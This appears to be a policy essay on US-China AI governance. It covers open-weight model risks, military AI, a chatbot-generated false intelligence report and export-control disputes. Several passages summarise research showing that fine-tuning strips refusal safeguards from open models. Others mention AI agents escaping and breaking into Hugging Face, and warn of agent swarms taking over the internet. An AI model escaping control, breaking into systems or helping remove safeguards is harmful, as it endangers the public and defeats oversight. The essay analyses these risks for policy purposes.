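In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' refusals hold up under tampering. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with special defences, to nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination. They then kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, they might have counted models that would answer anything but had lost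 much of their knowledge. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. After the most harmful attack on each, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

These models are far smaller than frontier models, and their answers may be wrong even when they are convincing. The experiment shows that a determined user can defeat refusal training, but it does not show that the models could help anyone build a weapon.

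GLM-5.3 is more worrying because it is much more capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Zhipu, also write that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove current safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, says removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

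Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release. Zhipu let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gave defenders a head start but did not make the published weights harder to tamper with.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking-related material while keeping general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Tse and colleagues call such filtering one of the most durable defences available. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the evidence for that claim. With few resources, its experiments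 reproduced a filtered model's apparent resistance to tampering in an unfiltered model by changing how the model's parameters were set up. The filtering may therefore have contributed little to that resistance.

Few developers seem to test how their open-weight models respond to hostile fine-tuning before releasing them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such pre-release tests.

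### The gap with closed models

Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The House committees compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months before, and conclude that the assumption of a six-month lag no longer holds for cybersecurity. But their five-month gap is close to Barry's estimate, and both estimates leave out the stronger models that companies keep private.

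The gap had looked larger in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a test in which a model must build a working attack from a known software flaw. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the assessment rated the top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive ability. By September, CAISI was calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

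A six-month gap helps defenders against hackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The gap would help much less against a biological weapon, because people's vulnerability to one can't be fixed in six months.

The House committees cite a recent attack as a warning. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case does not show how much the open model added. The attacker might have breached the banks with other tools, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to compare each release with what people can already get.

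### China's policy

Xi Jinping told the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Official media present open models as China's gift to the world. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praises Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open-source model.

Supporters also argue that openness improves security, because more people can look for flaws and fix them. Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks*, which summarises a New York Times article, says the American hacking incidents of 2026 strengthened this argument in China. Xinhua's Korean service claims that OpenAI used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

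The argument that openness makes models safer comes from ordinary software, where it works fairly well. Someone finds a bug, the maintainers fix it, and users install the update. With a model, finding a flaw may be easier than fixing it, because researchers don't yet know how to remove a dangerous ability reliably. An attacker who has the old weights also has no reason to install the new ones.

TC260 acknowledged some of this in version 2.0 of its framework, which Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warns that defects in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". Its proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, addresses the defects but not the criminal use.

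Webster thinks Beijing has allowed open releases to continue because the benefits have been large. Open models win Chinese companies users and investors abroad, and customers can run them on their own machines, which helps because the companies are short of chips. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because anyone trying to reach many people on the Chinese internet has to get past identity checks and surveillance. Developers also train some political censorship into the models. Fine-tuning can remove it, as the American company Perplexity showed in 2025 with a version of DeepSeek's R1 that discusses subjects the original avoided. But Perplexity's users were mostly outside China, where uncensored answers are less of a risk to Beijing.

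Webster expects that hacking could eventually lead China to favour control over openness, and there are signs that it is moving that way. The Straits Times reports that in the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including open ones. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while developers of the most sensitive models could not release them publicly or could offer them only inside China.

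In October China's government published a draft export control list that added 23 AI technologies (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at both would be covered. Thorbecke (The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026) reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow, not a decision to stop it.

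### American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favoured open models. It said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, which the administration hoped would be American. It left developers to choose between open and closed release. By October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* was calling Chinese laboratories the default source of open-weight models worldwide and arguing for a legal safe harbour to help American developers compete.

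A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. Models are harder to trace than network equipment because a company can download one, rename it and build it into another product.

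The executive branch has considered tougher measures but has mostly avoided them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, among the options. The blacklist would probably do little, since Zhipu is already on it and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese model developer over accusations of copying American models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that in November officials were discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. One of the two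 offices discussing the rule was the Treasury, which also leads the AI talks with Beijing.

### Do the two countries simply disagree?

Self-interest fits the record better than the idea that China believes in openness and the United States does not. The Chinese government encouraged open release while Chinese companies were behind and needed foreign users, and began discussing limits as their models approached the frontier. The US government wanted the world to build on American open models. When the world built on Chinese ones instead, the House committees described open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence and recommended that the United States build its own alternative.

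Self-interest does not explain everything. Moonshot made its flagship model less capable, although it announced this a week after the draft export controls appeared and may have been responding to them. The White House could have banned Chinese models and has not. Still, neither government seems committed to openness or secrecy as a principle, which leaves some room to bargain, and both countries would be harmed if a criminal gang used a freely available model to shut down a power grid.

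### What an agency could ask for

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that could almost serve as a template. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute could find no public safety framework from the company. DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to release its weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, applied separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

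| The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest existing open-weight model | None beyond the ordinary process |
| Equal to that model or above it | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

DeepSeek also promises to test such models without the safeguards of its own service, since that is how other people will run them.

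The lower tiers are the weak point because they depend on what competitors have already released. If one company publishes a model that is very good at hacking, every other company can, without further approval, publish one that is nearly as good. The argument for allowing this is that each later release may add little danger once the first model is available, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over a series of releases. A joint agency could set fixed limits instead.

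The agency could ask developers in both countries to try to strip a model's safeguards before release, measure how much the stripped model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and publish how the result compares with the limit. It could also ask them to give vetted defenders early access, as Zhipu did. The agency could check the results more easily than with closed models, because it could download the weights after release and repeat the test. It would probably catch a company that had lied, but too late to recall the model.

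China might refuse because a rule about open weights would mainly affect Chinese companies. The leading American models are closed, and Chinese officials could point out that closed models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian statistics service. A fairer rule would cover both open and closed models. The agency would test closed models with their safeguards on and check how well companies protect the weights, since a stolen model is effectively open. Chinese companies might still object to the delay from testing, because they compete partly by releasing new models quickly.

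American officials would object for different reasons. Trump's order on frontier models rules out a mandatory licence, and his administration's testing framework reportedly exempts lower-cost open models. Required tests could also delay the American open models that Congress wants to promote. If a Chinese model such as Kimi passed, it would have an international agency's approval while American officials were trying to discourage companies from using it, so some of them might prefer to have no joint test.

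## Whether a joint agency should cover military AI

An agency that tested frontier models would be testing tools that armed forces already use. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the United States attacked Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after Trump declared that the government would stop using them. The founders of a joint agency would have to decide whether it could cover military uses or only civilian ones.

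"Military AI" can mean autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command, or AI for intelligence and planning, and each would pose different problems for an agency. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, as a drone might after losing its radio link. Nuclear command includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the systems that brief leaders and the links that carry their orders, so AI could influence nuclear command without controlling a missile. Intelligence and planning work includes summarising intercepted messages and proposing targets, and an ordinary chatbot can do some of it.

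### What the two governments have accepted

The table lists the main texts, none of which is binding. Those marked REAIM come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which began in The Hague in 2023.

| Text | United States | China | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Responsible military use in general |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Proposed | Did not endorse | Legal review, testing, ability to switch systems off |
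| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained | Collecting governments' views |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Principles, including human control in nuclear matters |
| Biden-Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Principles for military use |
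| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned in the official readout | Human involvement in military decisions |

Support for the summit texts has fallen from about 60 countries at both The Hague and Seoul to 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña. The US-led declaration had more than 50 supporters by late 2024.

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records the two presidents' agreement that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never said this together before. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and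 the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, yet have not formally committed to forgo them.

The Lima statement is also narrower than the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier. The Seoul text called for human control over both the actions that inform a nuclear decision and those that carry it out. Suppose an AI early-warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack, and no person checked the warning before it reached a president. That would go against the Seoul text but not the Lima statement, because the president would still decide whether to fire.

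The two governments agree less about autonomous weapons. The United States backed a UN resolution on them in 2023 but voted against another in 2025, under Trump. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. China says it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but the definition it proposed in 2022 covers only weapons that meet several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely constrain them.

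Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding could cover all three uses of military AI, depending on which of his sentences describes the agreement. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a major operation. A drone that chose its own target would violate the understanding on the broadest reading, while the narrowest would let a general order an invasion and leave every later attack to machines.

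Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention armed forces. The Lima statement is much better evidence of agreement because both governments published it.

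### The Chinese cargo ship

In September 2026 CNN reported an incident that none of these texts would clearly have prevented. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

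*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up the result in the military's standard report format, which apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

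CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment, and a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment either. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, according to 王智远.

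He also suggests that the incident led to the warning line, because the two governments met to discuss AI two days after CNN's report. The timing is weak evidence. Neither government has linked the incident to the line, and according to Rudd, they had agreed on a line in principle in May.

People made all the important decisions in this case. An analyst asked the questions, the military prepared the boarding, and officials stopped it. The operation would therefore have satisfied even the broadest version of Bessent's formula. The people who acted on the report apparently did not realise how much of it came from a chatbot. Schuler notes that, according to CNN, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

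Speed makes it harder to check targets. Military Times reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and that software supplied hundreds of the coordinates. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many people can check targets at once. One target was a school, which was hit because of outdated intelligence, according to preliminary findings. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the mistake or whether a person had verified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the retired general Jack Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

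### The case for including military AI

A joint agency founded to prevent catastrophes would have reason to cover military AI, because military accidents could kill the most people. Nobody died when commercial AI agents escaped in the summer of 2026, but a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could kill millions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from members of an unofficial dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University. They say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it.

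Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the dialogue, worries that automated cyber defences could start a fight that neither government wanted. One country's system might respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

Supporters of inclusion can also argue that no clear line separates civilian models from military ones. The analyst in the cargo ship case used a chatbot. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026) describes private Chinese companies that used AI to analyse satellite images and public data, then published the movements of American forces. If the agency found that a widely used model often invented facts, that would matter to any navy that relied on the model. But the navy could read the published test results, so this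 argument supports testing commercial models more strongly than it supports inspecting armed forces.

The risk of evasion is harder to address. If the agency had no authority over military work, a government could move its most dangerous research into a military laboratory. An agent trained to break into foreign power grids would also be more dangerous than a coding assistant if it escaped.

A more hopeful reason, from Perry World House, is that the United States and China may find it easier to cooperate on AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI questions. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, another member of the dialogue, proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a similar ban on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Governments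 could promise these things without showing each other any software, but that also means they could do so in a joint statement and would not need an agency.

### Why defence ministries would refuse

To prove that a targeting system is safe, an army would have to show what the system looks for and when it fails. An enemy could use the same information to fool the system. Commercial companies also have secrets to protect, but their competitors wouldn't use them in an armed attack.

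Verification would be difficult even if both militaries cooperated. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, and the owner could install the autonomous version after the inspectors left. Perry World House argues that much of this technology began as commercial products, so the standards for testing it are partly public and easier to cite in an agreement than classified programmes. Public standards would help the two governments agree on how to test a system, but neither could use them to find out what the other had installed.

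The American military would probably use its influence to keep a joint agency out of military AI. Schuler reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from campaign planning to attacks. The ban on Anthropic followed a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The military would not accept those limits from an American supplier, so it is unlikely to accept them from an agency with Chinese members.

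China's army has given no sign of being more willing. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Including military AI would also change who negotiates. In Beijing, the remit of the foreign ministry's arms control department formally includes AI, but the AI dialogue has gone through trade officials. If the dialogue also had to satisfy two defence establishments, it would probably move much more slowly.

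Defence ministries have sometimes accepted foreign inspectors. Under a series of nuclear arms treaties, the first signed in 1987, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile bases. But those treaties covered objects that inspectors could count, and China never joined them. The last one, New START, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

### Civil aviation and nuclear safeguards

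Supporters of a purely civil agency can point to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets safety standards for air travel. Its 1944 founding treaty covers civil but not military aircraft, although governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their air forces. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore both belong to ICAO for much of the Cold War without opening their air bases to inspection.

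ICAO still investigated when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and when an American warship shot down an Iranian one in 1988. A joint AI agency could similarly leave out military systems but investigate when one harmed civilians. Secrecy would limit what it could find out. Moscow hid the Korean airliner's flight recorders for years, and ICAO could not complete its investigation until 1993, after Russia handed over the recordings.

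The nuclear precedent is less useful than it looks. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and similar checks might seem able to stop an army from misusing a commercial AI model. The inspectors rely partly on accounting. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If the inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are missing, which is roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

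This method works for plutonium because plutonium cannot be copied. A company that copies a model onto an army's computers still has the original, so an inspector who checked the company's servers would find nothing missing. Computer chips are easier to count, but counting them does not reveal what the army runs on them.

The safeguards also exist mainly to check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build any. Neither the United States nor China has promised to keep AI out of its armed forces, so a joint agency would have no such promise to check.

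### A civil agency and a separate military channel

The two governments could instead limit the agency to commercial models and leave military incidents to a separate channel between their armed forces. The agency would test a model the same way whether its buyer was a bank or a navy. The military channel would let officers warn each other about accidents without explaining how their systems worked.

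In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and reduces the risk of accidental escalation. The agreement does not limit either country's AI or provide any verification. The two militaries could also add AI to their regular meetings, which include talks on defence policy and safety at sea, without creating a new body.

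A channel like this might have helped if American forces had boarded the cargo ship. An American officer could have told a Chinese counterpart that the intelligence was wrong and that the boarding party was leaving. That message would have been more useful at that moment than any test of the chatbot, although more careful checking beforehand would have been better still.

The channel would work only if someone answered. Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. In Jiang's cyber scenario, the two sides might have only minutes. The governments could agree beforehand that a duty officer may acknowledge a warning and pass it on without taking a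 position. But an acknowledgement might not stop a retaliation already under way.

Keeping military AI out of the agency would give it some protection from military disputes. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks after the Speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. If tests for engineered viruses had belonged to the same institution as those talks, China could easily have stopped both. China also suspended climate talks at the same time, so separation would not fully protect the agency.

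Some incidents would not clearly belong to either channel. If an AI agent entered a Chinese ministry's computers from an American address, officials in Washington might not know at first whether it came from a company or from their own military. Each office might then wait for the other to call Beijing. To avoid this, the civil channel could cover any incident that affected civilians or the other country's computers, whoever had built the agent. In its first message, the government would need to say only that it had not ordered the intrusion and was trying to stop it. A government that had ordered the intrusion could lie, but in a real accident even an unverified message might give the other side a reason to wait before responding.

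AI in nuclear command probably belongs in talks about nuclear weapons, partly because Russia would not be a member of a US-China agency. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks in November. The leaders could address the gap between the Lima statement and the Seoul blueprint by agreeing that a person must check any AI-generated warning before it reaches a president. Jiang also wants the United States and China to define "meaningful human control", since otherwise each could use the phrase for a different amount of automation.

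Under this arrangement, no outsider would test models built only for the military, including the agents most skilled at attacking other countries' computers. Supporters of covering military AI are right that this is a serious gap. But if the two governments made military inspection a condition of founding the agency, they would probably never found it, and commercial models would go without joint tests too.

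## Suspicion that safety talk hides strategic aims

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. Many Chinese officials and analysts see moves like this as evidence that American talk about the dangers of AI hides strategic aims. Some Americans are just as suspicious of China's interest in AI talks.

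### The Chinese charge

Chinese critics rarely set out their case step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. The United States uses export controls to slow down Chinese AI companies, and keeps tightening them.
2. The Americans who warn most about AI's dangers also want to stay ahead of China.
3. The measures they propose would hold back Chinese companies more than American ones.
4. Talk of safety is therefore mainly a way to justify the controls and preserve the American lead.

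The November rule is good evidence that the controls are tightening. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences for advanced chips, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up in China. The Commerce Department says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks, so Chinese negotiators will discuss AI risks with a department that helped write the rule.

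Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson threatens countermeasures and says that the United States "abused export controls". Both ministries said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed.

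American enforcement has been looser than a policy of containment would suggest, though. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era chip rule, but did not do so until November 2026. Meanwhile, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The new rule may also have been timed as a bargaining tactic, since Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before meeting Xi.

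Much of the evidence that Americans link safety to their country's lead in AI comes from Anthropic. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also written that democracies "must lead" in AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an Anthropic policy paper cites an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

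The company's chief executive, Amodei, made the link again that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

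A Global Times editorial called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China but wants to slow it down. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source developers are among Anthropic's competitors. Some Chinese developers are suspicious too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

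Amodei's position is consistent. A country that is a year ahead can spend a few months on testing and still be ahead, while one that is level with its rival may fall behind whenever it pauses. But a Chinese developer can reason the same way and try to catch up before slowing down, so the argument gives Beijing no reason to accept second place.

The Chinese charge also treats the American government and company leaders as if they shared one strategy. Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted, and his administration had already dropped the word "safety" from much of its AI policy. The Commerce Department defended the November rule as a way to protect "sensitive American technology", not as a precaution against accidents or engineered viruses. The distinction between security and safety is harder to see in Chinese, which uses the word anquan for both.

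### The American charge

American suspicion of Beijing rests on a different set of claims:

1. Chinese companies copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge.
2. In AI talks, Chinese officials want technical knowledge, relief from chip controls, time to catch up and influence over international standards.
3. They could get all of these without making any Chinese model safer.
4. Beijing's interest in AI safety is therefore mainly a way to gain on the United States.

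The accusation of copying is about distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale of the campaigns and to how the companies got around American developers' restrictions on access from China.

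The agencies were careless with some details. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither had been released by then. The rest of the accusation may still be true, but the error is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry describes distillation as a common practice and says some American companies have distilled Chinese models. It accuses the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but asked Washington to avoid unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).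 The commerce ministry defended distillation in general more than it denied what the six companies had done. Xinhua's account includes no reply to the charge that the companies evaded the access restrictions.

Even if the accusation is entirely true, it is weak evidence of why Chinese diplomats come to AI talks. The agencies allege that Beijing probably knew about the copying, not that Beijing ordered it. Distilling Claude also requires Claude's answers, which a company can't get from a meeting with Treasury officials.

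Talks could still leak other useful knowledge. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that many safety techniques can also make models more capable. Developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips. RAND therefore suggests that the two countries discuss risk management and incident reporting but avoid technical details. Chinese researchers might eventually make the same discoveries, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

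American officials want to learn from the talks too. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She argued that without dialogue, the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that the Americans were using the talks to gather intelligence.

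There is good evidence that China has wanted relief from chip controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts "motivated to lift export controls". He rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. But he thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously, citing tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the results resembled his company's.

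The evidence on delay is much weaker. The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the talks until 2026, so it is hard to blame only China for the slow pace. China openly seeks influence over AI standards, partly through the World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States also hoped, in its AI Action Plan, that American models would become global standards.

### A selfish warning can still be true

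A drug company stands to gain from warning about a rival's medicine, but the medicine may still be dangerous, and testing is the way to find out. Similarly, Anthropic may gain from talking about how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the break-in still happened.

A speaker's motives matter more when nobody can check the claim. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast depends on his judgment, so it is fair to ask what he stands to gain from it. Motives also affect which remedies people propose. A developer that fears engineered viruses could ask for tests of every company's models, including its own. If it also asks for a ban on selling chips to its competitors, it needs a separate argument for the ban.

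Some who question American motives accept that the risks are real. Xiao, who drew attention to Anthropic's commercial interest, had written four months earlier that the dangers of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse deserved particular attention. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, objects to treating every AI question as one of "technological containment", but wants the two countries to discuss testing and major incidents. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) alleges an "ulterior motive" of market dominance, but concedes that there are "legitimate safety concerns" about AI.

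Governments can also act on a shared danger without trusting each other. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that a line for warning each other of AI incidents requires the two countries only to admit that both are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that such a line is feasible but doubts that it would do much to reduce competition.

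### What would a frightened government do?

A costly signal is an act that requires so much sacrifice that a government would be unlikely to do it unless it meant what it said. Such an act isn't enough to show that a government fears AI if the act also helps it beat a rival or control its critics, because the government might have done it anyway.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more an observer can learn from a government's restraint than from its pledges. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government really fears catastrophic risk. A frightened government would announce a voluntary safety pact 90 percent of the time, and an indifferent one 80 percent of the time, because the pact demands little. Seeing the pact should raise the observer's estimate only to 53 percent. Now suppose that a frightened government would hold back its country's best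 model for months 30 percent of the time, and an indifferent one only 2 percent of the time. Seeing the model held back should raise the estimate from 50 to 94 percent. Not seeing this should lower it only to 42 percent, since even frightened governments often fail to act.

The table applies the test to restraints that each government has placed on its own developers.

| Restraint | Cost to developers | Another possible motive |
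|---|---|---|
| US accord with AI companies, September 2026 | Small, because it is voluntary | Avoiding pressure for regulation |
| US order cutting foreigners off from Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | High, but temporary for Fable | Keeping hacking tools from rivals |
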